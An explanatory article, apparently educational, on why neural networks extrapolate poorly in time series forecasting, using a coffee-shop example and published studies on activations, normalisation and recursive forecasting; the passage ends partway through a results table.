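# Why neural networks extrapolate poorly in time series forecasting, and how fitting noise differs from fitting a pattern that later changes

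## What does a forecasting model learn from, and in what ways can it fail?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a city's hourly electricity demand. Time series forecasting predicts future values from past ones, sometimes with other information such as prices or holidays. A recurring weakness of neural networks is that they can match the past of a series closely and still forecast it badly. This can happen because the future values are unlike any in the training data, because the network learned random variation, or because it learned a real pattern that then changed.

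### From one series to many training examples

Suppose a shop sells coffee by the bag, and its sales over nine months are 120, 80, 110, 95, 105, 90, 115, 85 and 120. Customers stock up, so a quiet month tends to follow a busy one. Each month's sales equal 180 minus 0.8 times the previous month's sales, plus or minus a random amount that can't be predicted from past sales.

A forecasting model learns from examples, each with an input and a correct answer, and a single series can supply many of them. The input is the lookback window, the stretch of past values that the model receives. The answer is the next value or values, and the horizon is the number of steps ahead that the model must forecast. With a window of three months and a horizon of one, the first example from the coffee series has the input 120, 80, 110 and the answer 95. Sliding the window forward a month gives the input 80, 110,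 95 and the answer 105, and the whole series yields six examples. In general, a series of T values yields T − L − H + 1 examples for a window of length L and a horizon of H.

*Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes the usual training set as built this way, with a step of one. Real windows are longer than the shop's. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) tested windows of 168 and 504 steps with horizons from 24 to 504. Neighbouring windows share almost all their values, so ten thousand windows from one series contain far less independent information than ten thousand unrelated photographs.

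The shortest possible window, one month, keeps the arithmetic visible. It gives eight examples:

| This month's sales | Value from the rule | Next month's sales | Random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 84 | 80 | −4 |
| 80 | 116 | 110 | −6 |
| 110 | 92 | 95 | +3 |
| 95 | 104 | 105 | +1 |
| 105 | 96 | 90 | −6 |
| 90 | 108 | 115 | +7 |
| 115 | 88 | 85 | −3 |
| 85 | 112 | 120 | +8 |

A forecaster in real life has only the first and third columns.

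### The network and its error

A forecasting model is a function from the lookback window to the horizon, with adjustable numbers that in a neural network are mostly weights. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The outputs feed the next layer of units. The ReLU activation, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* describes as the most popular choice, returns its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. The tanh activation squeezes any input into the range between −1 and 1, so its curve flattens at both ends. With enough units, a network can fit almost any set of examples.

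Training starts from arbitrary weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on the training examples. The usual measure of error is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the forecasts and the actual values. On the eight coffee examples, the true rule has a mean squared error of 27.5, which comes entirely from the random parts. Because the differences are squared, one miss of 10 counts as much as a hundred misses of 1.

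An error of 27.5 is hard to judge on its own, so forecasters compare every model with simple baselines such as the last value, the value one season ago, or the historical average. On the coffee examples, repeating the last value gives an error of 725, because the series swings back and forth, while always forecasting the average of 100 gives 187.5. The right baseline depends on the series. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that the last value is the best forecast in theory when each value equals the previous one plus a random change, which is nearly true of share prices. Any model that beats that baseline on such a series has done so by luck.

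A forecasting model should be judged by its error on data that played no part in training, and these test data should come after the training data. Many other machine learning tasks allow a random split, but in a time series this puts later months into training and earlier months into the test, so the model gets information that no forecaster would have had. Hewamalage and colleagues also warn against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it, because future values then accidentally affect the training inputs. They defend random splits only when the series' behaviour stays constant and the model uses only a fixed window of past values and has already captured the dependence between them. If the behaviour changes, the test data must come after the training data. Even a test period at the very end of the record cannot show a sudden break that happens later.

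### Signal, noise and overfitting

The signal is the part of a series' movement that a model could in principle predict from the information available at the time, and the noise is the rest. In the coffee series, the second column of the table is the signal and the fourth is the noise. The boundary depends on the model's inputs. If a street festival lifts sales one month, the jump is noise to a model that receives only past sales and signal to one that also receives the festival calendar.

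The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise, where variance means the average squared distance from the mean. It sets a ceiling on R², the share of a series' variance that a forecast explains:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of the series)

R² is one for a perfect forecast, zero for always forecasting the average, and negative for a forecast worse than the average. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, show that the highest possible R² is the signal-to-noise ratio divided by one plus that ratio. A ratio of 1 limits R² to 0.5, and a ratio of 0.25 limits it to 0.2. In their experience, an R² of 0.5 is rare for noisy observational data, and even 0.02 would be huge for financial returns.

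Models usually fall short of the highest R² the noise allows, and the shortfall is worse when the signal is weak. In one of their simulations, with 200 observations and 100 predictors, a carefully tuned linear method reached an R² of about 0.45 out of a possible 0.5 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, but only 0.1 out of a possible 0.2 at a ratio of 0.25. A short record can also make a rule look more accurate than it is. The true coffee rule has an R² of 0.85 on its eight monthly examples by chance, although over a very long record its R² would be only 0.64 (the square of 0.8).

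Overfitting means matching the training data so closely that forecasts on new data get worse. It often appears during training. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* reports that iTransformer, a well-known forecasting network, reached its lowest test error on hourly data from an electricity transformer after the third pass through the training data, and that the error then rose as training continued.

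Statisticians explain overfitting by splitting the expected error into parts, a split that *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) traces to work by Geman and colleagues in 1992:

expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + variance

If the shop's same eight months could be repeated many times, with the same inputs but new random noise each time, we could fit the model separately to each version. Bias is the gap between the average of those fitted models and the true signal. Variance is how far the individual fitted models scatter around that average. The noise variance is the lowest expected squared error any model can achieve on new data.

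Two extreme models show the tradeoff between bias and variance. A model that always forecasts the average has almost no variance, since the average hardly changes from one version to the next. But after a month of 120 it forecasts 100 where the signal is 84, and this bias of 16 adds 256 to the squared error. A model that passes exactly through all eight examples has no bias at those inputs, because the random parts cancel out over many versions. But each version's forecast includes its own random parts, so the model's variance equals the noise variance. Its expected error on new data at those inputs is therefore 27.5 + 27.5 = 55, twice the floor. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes a general tendency for more complex models to have lower bias and higher variance. Very large networks don't always follow this tendency.

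### When the series itself changes

All of this assumes that new data behave like the old. A series is stationary when its statistical properties, such as its mean, variance and dependence on its own past, stay constant over time. *Stationarity and differencing*, a page from a Duke University forecasting course, explains that such a series is relatively easy to forecast because the forecaster only has to assume that those properties will stay the same. Many real series are non-stationary because they grow, follow the seasons, become more or less volatile, or jump to a new level after a sudden event.

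For a forecasting model, two kinds of change matter. Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, separate them by writing the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y as a product:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The first factor describes which inputs occur, and the second describes what tends to follow each input. Covariate shift is a change in the first factor alone. For example, electricity use or road traffic may rise year after year, so later windows contain higher values than the training windows. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a replaced or recalibrated sensor, which changes the size of the readings but not the process being measured.

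Concept drift is a change in the second factor, so the same input now leads to a different outcome. A new law, economic regime or customer habit can cause it. Berthelier and colleagues show it in the record of a single electricity user, where similar lookback windows are followed by quite different continuations. They note that drift also harms training, because the training set then pairs similar inputs with conflicting outcomes.

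Terminology varies between papers. Coqueret and Laguerre call concept drift "posterior drift". *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) uses "concept drift" only for changes in the link between a series and outside variables, and calls changes in a series' dependence on its own past "temporal shift". Under this narrower definition, a shop that forecasts from its own sales alone has no concept drift, even if its customers' behavior changes.

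Covariate shift need not hurt much. If busy months become more common but stay within the range of the training data, a good model keeps working. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a standard correction, which gives more weight in training to examples whose inputs are more common in the new period. The correction requires every new input to have had some chance of occurring in the training period. Inputs beyond the old range had no such chance, so reweighting old examples cannot correct for them, and the model has to extrapolate.

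### Three failures of one small shop

Return to the coffee shop after month nine, and let the next three months go in three different ways.

In the first version a street festival lifts sales in month 10 to 160. Customers stock up as they always have, so the old rule still holds and sales fall to 50 and then recover to 140. Suppose the shop's model is a small tanh network that learned the rule perfectly between 80 and 120, the range of its training inputs, and whose output stays level beyond it. After the month of 160 it forecasts 84, the same as after a month of 120. After the month of 50 it forecasts 116. (No model could have foreseen the festival from past sales, so only months 11 and 12 count.)

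In the second version, sales of 90, 105 and 100 still follow the old rule, with fresh random parts. The model is a larger network that fits all eight training examples exactly. After a month of 120 it forecasts 80, because 80 followed 120 last time. That 80 included a random part of −4 that will not come back.

In the third version, the shop starts a subscription scheme in month 10. Customers stop stocking up, and a busy month now tends to lead to another. The new rule for next month's sales is 20 plus 0.8 times this month's sales. Sales are 115, 110 and 105, all well inside the old range. The small network that learned the old rule perfectly still forecasts a slump after every busy month.

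| What went wrong | Actual sales | Forecasts | Training error | Test error | Test error of the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs left the training range | 50, 140 | 84, 116 | 27.5 | 866 | 2 |
| Model learned noise | 90, 105, 100 | 80, 115, 90 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Pattern changed | 115, 110, 105 | 84, 88, 92 | 27.5 | 538 | 5 |

In every row the training error is low and the test error is several times higher, so people often confuse the three and call all of them overfitting. Always forecasting 100 would have beaten the network in both the second version, with an error of 42, and the third, with an error of 117, so a shopkeeper who saw only those scores could not tell whether the network had learned noise or had correctly learned last year's customer behavior. Coqueret and Laguerre derive a formula for linear models in which noise and drift add separate terms to the error, but a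 test score gives only their sum.

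## What does a neural network predict outside the range of its training data?

The coffee shop's tanh network forecast 84 bags after the festival month of 160, because its output stayed level outside the range of its training inputs. A ReLU network that had learned the same rule would have continued the old line. It would have forecast 52 bags after the month of 160 and 140 after the month of 50, against actual sales of 50 and 140. Both networks follow the rule perfectly inside the training range, so nobody could have used training error to choose between them.

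### What universal approximation covers

Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough neural network can come as close as you like to any continuous function on a bounded region, but they don't establish that it can extrapolate beyond that region. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), for example, proves the result for compact sets, such as the interval from 0 to 10 for a single input. As van Nuland (2023) points out in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, such theorems do not rule out errors that grow exponentially with the size of the input. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

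No neural network with ordinary activation functions can stay close to sin(x) or the exponential function along the whole number line. In a ReLU network, for example, each unit is zero on one side of a kink and a straight line on the other. The network has finitely many kinks, so past the last one its output is a single straight line. A sine wave keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, so any straight line eventually misses it by at least 1, and an exponential curve grows faster than any straight line.

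### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that a ReLU network of any depth and width becomes linear far enough out along any direction from the origin (the point where all inputs are zero). The proof doesn't establish how far that is, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the change usually happens right at the edge of the training data.

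Their Theorem 1 concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained on squared error. Take any direction v, go out a distance t to the point tv, and then go a further distance h. As t grows, the slope of the network's output f over that last stretch,

(f(tv + hv) − f(tv)) ÷ h

approaches a constant that depends only on the training data and the direction. The remaining gap shrinks at the rate O(1/t), so doubling the distance roughly halves it. The cause is the way units switch on and off. A ReLU unit is on when its weighted inputs plus its constant are positive. Far from the origin the constant hardly matters, so the direction alone settles which units are on, and the share of units still to switch falls in proportion to 1/t. When no unit switches, the output is a fixed sum of straight lines.

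The proof assumes the "neural tangent kernel regime", an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a particular scale and learns in infinitely small steps. Training then gives the same function as kernel regression, a classical statistical method that mathematicians can analyse exactly. Real networks meet none of these conditions, so Xu and colleagues checked the result on more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each trained network they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 predictions along each, out to ten times the size of the training range, and fitted a straight line to each set of predictions. More than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99. (Xu and colleagues write "always" in the main text, but the detailed results in their appendix give the 96%.) The 0.99 threshold is demanding, since a straight line fitted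 to x² between 1 and 11 has an R² of about 0.96.

In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) found an exception within the same theory. When the origin lies outside the training data, the network extrapolates quadratically to test points very close to the origin.

Suppose that a ReLU network learns y = x² from inputs between 0 and 10. At the edge the curve has height 100 and slope 20. If the network continues the tangent, it predicts 100 + 20(x − 10), and its error is exactly (x − 10)². A trained network's last piece is more likely to be a chord that cuts the curve at two points. If its last kink is at 8, the piece runs from 64 to 100 with slope 18, and the predictions are lower still:

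| x | True value | Continuing the tangent | Continuing the chord from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 121 | 120 | 118 |
| 15 | 225 | 200 | 190 |
| 20 | 400 | 300 | 280 |

At x = 11, the error is less than 3% in both columns, so a test there would look reassuring. At x = 20, the errors are 25% and 30%.

More training data from the same range doesn't help a network extrapolate. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained ReLU networks with 12 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, using 5 to 150 points. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the kinks to better places, all inside the range.

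### Which targets a ReLU network gets right

Xu and colleagues trained networks on inputs within −1 to 1 and tested them on inputs up to 10. The networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They could learn a sum of absolute values, which follows a straight line in every direction from the origin, but only with suitable training settings. They learned linear functions reliably if the training data covered enough directions.

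Theorem 2 states that last condition exactly. If the region that supplies the training inputs contains a connected set that reaches in every direction from the origin, such as a cube around it, the network converges to the true linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows, again in the idealised regime. The condition is necessary in practice too. When the experimenters fixed one input at 0.1, or allowed only positive values for some inputs, the errors outside the range became much larger. A ReLU network can have a different slope in each direction, and positive inputs do not determine the slope on the negative side.

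A window of raw sales figures contains only positive numbers, so it fails the theorem's condition. Subtracting the training average fixes that for the coffee shop, whose inputs then run from −20 to 20. But the theorem also assumes unlimited, noise-free training examples. The shop has eight noisy ones, and the straight line that fits them best has a slope of −0.93 instead of the true −0.8. Extended beyond the training data, that line predicts 44 after the month of 160 and 147 after the month of 50. Its test error is 40, compared with 2 for the true rule and 866 for the tanh network. So a ReLU network would have continued in a straight line, as the true rule does, but a small error in the slope produces a larger prediction error the further the input is from the training data.

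### Tanh and sigmoid networks flatten, and GELU networks do not

Tanh and sigmoid units level off when their input is large in either direction, so the predictions of networks built from them approach a constant far outside the training range. Ziyin and colleagues proved this for tanh networks of any depth and width. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved that the approach is exponentially fast for networks with one input and one output.

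The constant can differ from the last value in the training data. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on x² between −3 and 3, where x² is 9 at both ends. Their ReLU network continued roughly as 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. Their sigmoid network kept rising past the edges and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because its units reached their limits one after another. The coffee shop example simplified this by having the network level off exactly at the edges of its range.

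Dakhmouche and Gorji blame the flattening on a lack of variety in a network's building blocks, and they propose adding together several small sigmoid networks of different depths. On a sine wave this cut the error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082, and on a quadratic from 0.218 to 0.149. When the target was a tanh curve, which a standard network continues correctly, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On hourly electricity transformer data the new design had 23% less error than the standard network over the shortest of four test windows, but only 1% less over the longest. These are averages of three runs, and the paper compares the design only with a standard network, not with any simple baseline. They prove their main claim, that models without enough variety must miss some functions badly, only when every building block solves the same linear differential equation. The proof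 therefore covers fixed sets of exponentials and sine waves but not tanh networks.

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A single GELU unit rises in a straight line on one side and goes to zero on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that 14 of 15 GELU networks of different widths diverged on both sides. In their network for x², 34 of the 64 units had positive input weights and rose to the right, while the other 30 had negative input weights and rose to the left, so the network's output grows without limit in both directions. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the true value is 40,000. The one network that did not diverge on both sides was poorly fitted, and all its input weights had ended up positive.

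### Building periodicity into the activation

Many series repeat daily, weekly or yearly, and neither a straight line nor a constant can continue a cycle. If the input is the date itself, every future date lies outside the training range. Using a sine as the activation seems the obvious remedy, but it makes training hard because shifting a unit's input by a full cycle changes nothing, which creates infinitely many equally good solutions. Ziyin and colleagues proposed the Snake activation instead:

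Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax) ÷ a

In Snake, the number a sets the frequency of the wave. The slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative, so the function keeps rising like ReLU, with a wave added. The straight parts of different units can cancel, leaving a sum of waves. Ziyin and colleagues proved that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function along the whole number line. In their test on a sine wave, the network continued it at the right frequency but a slightly wrong height.

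Their theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) found that training often doesn't reach them. The Snake networks in that study consistently failed to continue periodic signals, whether *a* was fixed or learned. Training often pushed the frequency as high as possible instead of finding the true one. The wave in Snake has a height of 1/*a*, so at a high frequency it almost vanishes, and the network can then fit the training points with nearly straight pieces, as a ReLU network would. In the simplest test, a single Snake unit was trained on a signal generated by another Snake unit with *a* = 1. Its *a* started between 0.7 and 1.3, and in most runs it settled at a wrong value nearby.

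A small error in frequency becomes a large error in timing over a long forecast. If a network learns a weekly cycle as 7.07 days instead of 7, the error is 1%, but after 50 weeks the forecast is three and a half days out and puts the weekend's peak in the middle of the week. Belcak and Wattenhofer had more success with recurrent networks, which forecast step by step from their own earlier outputs. The best results came from training a population of simple networks, each with its own guess at the period, and generating new guesses from the best ones.

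### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks that take images or text as input, with thousands of numbers per input. They found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions drift towards a constant close to the best forecast that ignores the input. Under squared error, that forecast is the average of the training targets.

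Kang and colleagues measured how unusual a set of inputs was by training a separate small model to tell it apart from the training set, with scores from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always correct). Across eight datasets and three measures of error, the network's predictions moved closer to a constant value as the score rose. The researchers traced this effect to the network's weights, which respond to only a few directions in the data. Unfamiliar inputs lie less along those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the constants inside the network. Some inputs don't follow this pattern, such as images altered on purpose to fool the network.

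This result and that of Xu and colleagues hold under different conditions, so they need not conflict. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of divergence to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves, for the same idealised networks that Xu and colleagues studied, that one such layer keeps the output bounded at any distance from the data. The inputs are also unfamiliar in different ways. Rotating or blurring a photograph does not make its pixel values larger, and the theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of limited size. None of their eight datasets is a time series, so the drift towards a constant may not occur when a series grows to twice its old level.

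Even where it occurs, it doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Always forecasting 100 for the coffee shop after the festival would have given an error of 2,050, more than twice the tanh network's.

### A defect of networks, or a problem without a unique answer?

Rocha and colleagues argue that neural networks extrapolate poorly because of limits on which functions they can represent. A ReLU network can exactly compute only functions made of straight pieces. When trained on the absolute value of x, which consists of two straight pieces, it extrapolates with almost no error, but when trained on x² it fails. They reason that too little data or poor training would have made it fail on both. Making the network larger only adds more kinks inside the training range. Dakhmouche and Gorji draw a similar contrast with physics, where the equations for fluid flow hold even for kinds of flow that nobody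 used to find them.

Statisticians usually hold that extrapolation has no unique answer without an added assumption, because infinitely many functions agree inside the training range and differ outside it. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021) explains that inputs outside the range never enter the training error, so they have no influence on the fitted function there. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) lists the usual assumptions, such as that the function keeps rising, repeats or stays smooth, or that a known mechanism produced the data. On this view, a network that continues in a straight line relies on an assumption, as any other method does.

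Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, put numbers on this. Compare x² with 4 to the power x − 1. Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and halfway between they are 2.25 and 2. At x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Suppose that two candidate rules differ by a typical amount ε inside the training range, and that we have n observations with noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that any method of choosing between the rules from those observations must, for at least one of them, be right with a probability of at most

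Φ(√n × ε ÷ 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is a hundredth of the noise, 100 observations give at most 52%, hardly better than a coin toss, and 10,000 give at most 69%. More data does help in the end, but there are always other candidates with a smaller gap.

They then trained the same tanh network twice on one cycle of a sine wave. With x as its input, the network's average error over the next cycle was 155.9% of the average size of the wave. With sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs, the error was 0.3%, although both versions had the same training error. The second version is an easy case, since one of the inputs is the answer. It works because sin(x) and cos(x) take the same values in every cycle, so future inputs stay within the training range.

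In a harder test, models learned to predict a real planet's orbital period from its distance to its star and the star's mass. They were trained on planets close to their stars and tested on planets further out. A network given the raw numbers had an error of 79.0%. Kepler's third law is a straight line when the numbers are converted to logarithms, and a straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.8%. A network given the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9%, because the test distances were still outside the training range and the network did not continue the line.

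A wrong assumption can also be hard to notice. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network waves whose frequency was 10% off. Its error was lower than that of a network with the right frequency inside the training range, but about 30 times as high outside it. Supplying the right waves for only some of four linked inputs gave a worse result than supplying no waves.

Rocha and colleagues partly agree with the statisticians. They require the training data to determine which of the functions a network can represent is the right one. They note that a ReLU network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but after training on three teeth it would not produce the other forty-seven. The two sides still disagree about whether a learning system can find the right assumption for itself, as a person does when they see a few cycles of a wave and expect another.

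Networks might learn such assumptions by first training on many other series. Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM, a forecasting network pretrained in this way. It continued the sine wave with an error of 8.9%, far lower than that of the network trained from scratch. They then gave it values from a polynomial that nearly matches the sine over that cycle but diverges sharply afterwards. TimesFM continued those values as a sine wave too, with an error of 99.8% against the polynomial. Its training had evidently given it a bias towards waves, which helps when the series is a wave. On an exponential curve, its error was 29.6% even with logarithms supplied.

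No network can extrapolate every series correctly, because the training data don't determine a unique continuation, but the assumption a particular network makes can still be a poor one. In a standard network, that assumption comes mainly from the activation function, which the designer usually chose for ease of training. Simple baselines also make assumptions, but theirs are explicit. Repeating the last value assumes a constant level, and repeating last year's value assumes a yearly cycle.

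A forecaster can sometimes test the assumption. Aguilar and colleagues ran 300 trials comparing four ways of presenting the inputs to a model on the sine wave. Cross-validation, which holds out parts of the training range in turn, selected the periodic version in 81% of trials. Holding out a strip just past the edge of the training range selected it in every trial, because the candidates' predictions had begun to differ there. In a steadily growing series, the latest and highest values can serve as that strip, as long as the rule that produced them continues to hold.

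## When does forecasting take a network outside that range?

Every forecast is for a later time than the training data, but a network has to extrapolate only if its inputs lie outside the training range. For example, a series that starts at 100 and grows by 5% a month reaches 1,868 after 60 months and 3,355 a year later. A network trained on the first 60 months may have to extrapolate a long way or not at all, depending on how the series is represented in its inputs.

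### The date or the recent past

A time-index model receives only the date, such as the month number, and returns a value, so every forecast is an extrapolation. If the network's output stays level at 1,868, its forecast for month 72 is 44% too low. If the output keeps rising in a straight line at its month 60 slope, about 91 a month, the forecast is about 2,960, or 12% too low.

Woo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deep Time-index Models for Time Series Forecasting*, showed that such a network can match its training data closely and still give useless forecasts. Their method, DeepTime, measures time relative to each forecast. The lookback window and the horizon together run from 0 to 1, so if they are equally long, the horizon always covers the upper half. During training, DeepTime refits the network's last layer to each lookback window and adjusts the other layers so that the refitted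 network forecasts the following horizon well. This puts positions in the horizon within the training range. On readings from an electricity transformer, DeepTime had an error of 0.166 over the next 96 steps, compared with 0.251 for a network fitted from scratch to each lookback window. Adding calendar dates as inputs to DeepTime lowered its training error but raised its test error to 0.226.

Most forecasting networks receive recent values instead of the date, so their inputs leave the training range only when the level, the slope or the combination of values in the window is new. In the growing series the level is new, because the forecast for month 72 starts from 3,195 and no training input exceeded 1,779. The slope would be new if growth rose from 5% to 8%. A new combination is harder to notice. The coffee shop's first nine months alternate between sales above 100 and sales below 100,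 so a two-month window of 115 and 118 is unlike anything in the training data, even though each number is ordinary on its own.

Recent values can be useful inputs even when they fall outside the training range. The growing series is a curve when plotted against the date, but a straight line when plotted against the previous month's value, because each value is 1.05 times the last. A ReLU network that learned this line could continue it correctly, while a tanh network would still level off.

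### Differences and logarithms

Forecasters can often transform a series so that the network's inputs stay within the training range. Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous value. The network forecasts the next change, and the forecaster adds it to the last known value. This works for a series that rises by a fixed amount each month. When a series grows by a fixed percentage, the changes grow too, so the forecaster first takes natural logarithms, which turn multiplying by 1.05 into adding about 0.0488.

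| Form of the series | Month 1 | Month 60 | Month 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 105 | 1,868 | 3,355 |
| Change since last month | 5 | 89 | 160 |
| Change in the logarithm | 0.0488 | 0.0488 | 0.0488 |

A network trained on changes in the logarithm receives the same input in month 72 as in month 1. It forecasts a change of 0.0488 for each of the next twelve months, and adding these changes to the logarithm of 1,868 gives the logarithm of the correct value, 3,355.

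Each step discards information. Differencing removes the level. If the product has only 4,000 possible buyers, growth must slow as sales approach that number, but a network that receives only changes can't learn this. Logarithms remove absolute size, so in training a 10% miss counts the same at 100 as at 3,000. They also don't work for zero or negative values. After both steps, the forecaster has to add up the forecast changes, which also adds up their errors. If each forecast monthly change is too high by 0.005 on the log scale, the forecast a year ahead is about 6% too high.

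### Reversible instance normalisation

Most recent forecasting networks rescale each window separately. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, introduced the usual method, known as RevIN:

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the lookback window.
2. Subtract the mean from every value and divide by the standard deviation.
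3. Multiply the result by one learned number and add another.
4. Let the network forecast from these rescaled values.
5. Reverse step 3 on the forecast.
6. Multiply by the standard deviation and add the mean back.

For the growing series with a twelve-month window, the values in the window after step 2 always run from −1.40 to 1.65, whichever month the window ends in, and the value a year after the window is always 7.50 on the same scale. The network can therefore learn the right answer from early windows and reuse it later. For the window that ends in month 60, which has a mean of 1,449 and a standard deviation of 254, step 6 gives 1,449 + 7.50 × 254 = 3,354, which is correct apart from rounding.

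RevIN's benefit depends on the data. Berthelier and colleagues compared it with standard normalisation, which uses one mean and one standard deviation from the whole training set. They forecast 24 steps from windows of 168 steps. On later dates, RevIN cut the error from 20.56 to 8.52 for electricity customers in the training set, and from 23.55 to 0.93 for customers outside it. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing differences in size between customers. On road traffic, RevIN raised the error from 6.51 to 7.30. The traffic data had changed little between training and test, and rescaling each window made the two sets less alike. The learned numbers in steps 3 and 5 made almost no difference.

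RevIN discards the window's level and scale, which can matter for the forecast. Suppose the coffee shop uses a two-month window. Step 2 turns sales of 80 then 100 and sales of 100 then 120 into the same input, so the network must give both the same rescaled forecast. After step 6, the second window's forecast is exactly 20 bags higher than the first's. Under the shop's true rule, it should be 16 bags lower, 84 instead of 100. Berthelier and colleagues give a similar example with a signal that stops rising at a ceiling. RevIN also works best when the relation between the window and the horizon stays the same, as it does in the growing series. In the real data Berthelier and colleagues examined, that relation changed over time.

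*Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) proposes removing only part of the window's own mean and scale, so that the network still receives some information about both. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the method removes.

### Forecasts built on forecasts

A network's own errors can also push it out of range when it forecasts several steps ahead. In recursive forecasting, a model predicts one step, then uses that prediction as if it were a real value to predict the next. In direct forecasting, a separate model or output predicts each step from real values only.

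The straight line fitted to the coffee shop's examples was slightly too steep, at −0.93 instead of −0.8. Starting from a month of 120, recursive forecasts drift away from the true rule:

| Months ahead | True rule | Fitted line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0 | 81.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 112.8 | 117.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 6.0 |

All these values are inside the training range, so the growing gap comes only from feeding forecasts back in as inputs. If the one-step slope is b, the slope after h steps is b^h, and a small error in b is multiplied by about h × |b|^(h−1). For a slope of −0.8, this factor is 1.6 after two steps and 1.9 after three. For a slope of 0.3, it is 0.6 after two steps, so recursion shrinks the error.

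Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, derived a general version of this factor. They showed that recursive forecasts need not have more bias and less variance than direct ones, although forecasters used to assume they did. For linear models with two past values as inputs, repeating a one-step model can produce any two-step rule, so neither approach has more bias. Repeating a nonlinear model creates new terms, such as squares of past values, which may bring the forecast closer to the truth or take it further away. In 50 runs of very small networks on electricity transformer data, recursive forecasts two steps ahead had a lower average error but varied more from run to run. In simulations, direct forecasts did better when most of the noise came from measurement, and recursive ones did better when it came from the process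 itself.

Direct forecasting avoids the feedback but has fewer examples to learn from. With nine months of sales and a one-month window, the coffee shop has eight examples for forecasting one month ahead and six for three months ahead. Direct forecasting also doesn't help when the input window is already out of range.

How recursive forecasts behave outside the training range depends on the network. Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, analysed networks with tanh-like units and a direct link from the last value to the forecast. If the weight ρ on that link is between −1 and 1, recursive forecasts stay within fixed limits and may settle at a single value, so the network can't follow a series that keeps growing. For example, a network with no constant, ρ = 0.5 and one tanh unit of weight 4 has long-run limits of −8 and 8. Thielbar and Dickey also cite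 a 2005 comparison by Teräsvirta in which networks fitted without constraints tended to give explosive forecasts.

### The airline passengers

Faraway and Chatfield (1998), in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, studied these problems using a well-known record of monthly international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. Passenger numbers rise over the years, and the seasonal swings grow with them. They trained small networks on the first eleven years and forecast the twelfth, whose peak of 622,000 passengers was the highest in the record. They compared the networks with the "airline model", a standard statistical model that takes logarithms and then removes the monthly and yearly changes.

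The table gives sums of squared errors, with passengers in hundreds of thousands. "One month ahead" means the model received the true value of each month before forecasting the next. "Whole year" means it forecast all twelve months recursively.

| Model and past months used | Weights | Training | One month ahead | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 1, 2 and 12 months back, 2 hidden units | 11 | 2.17 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
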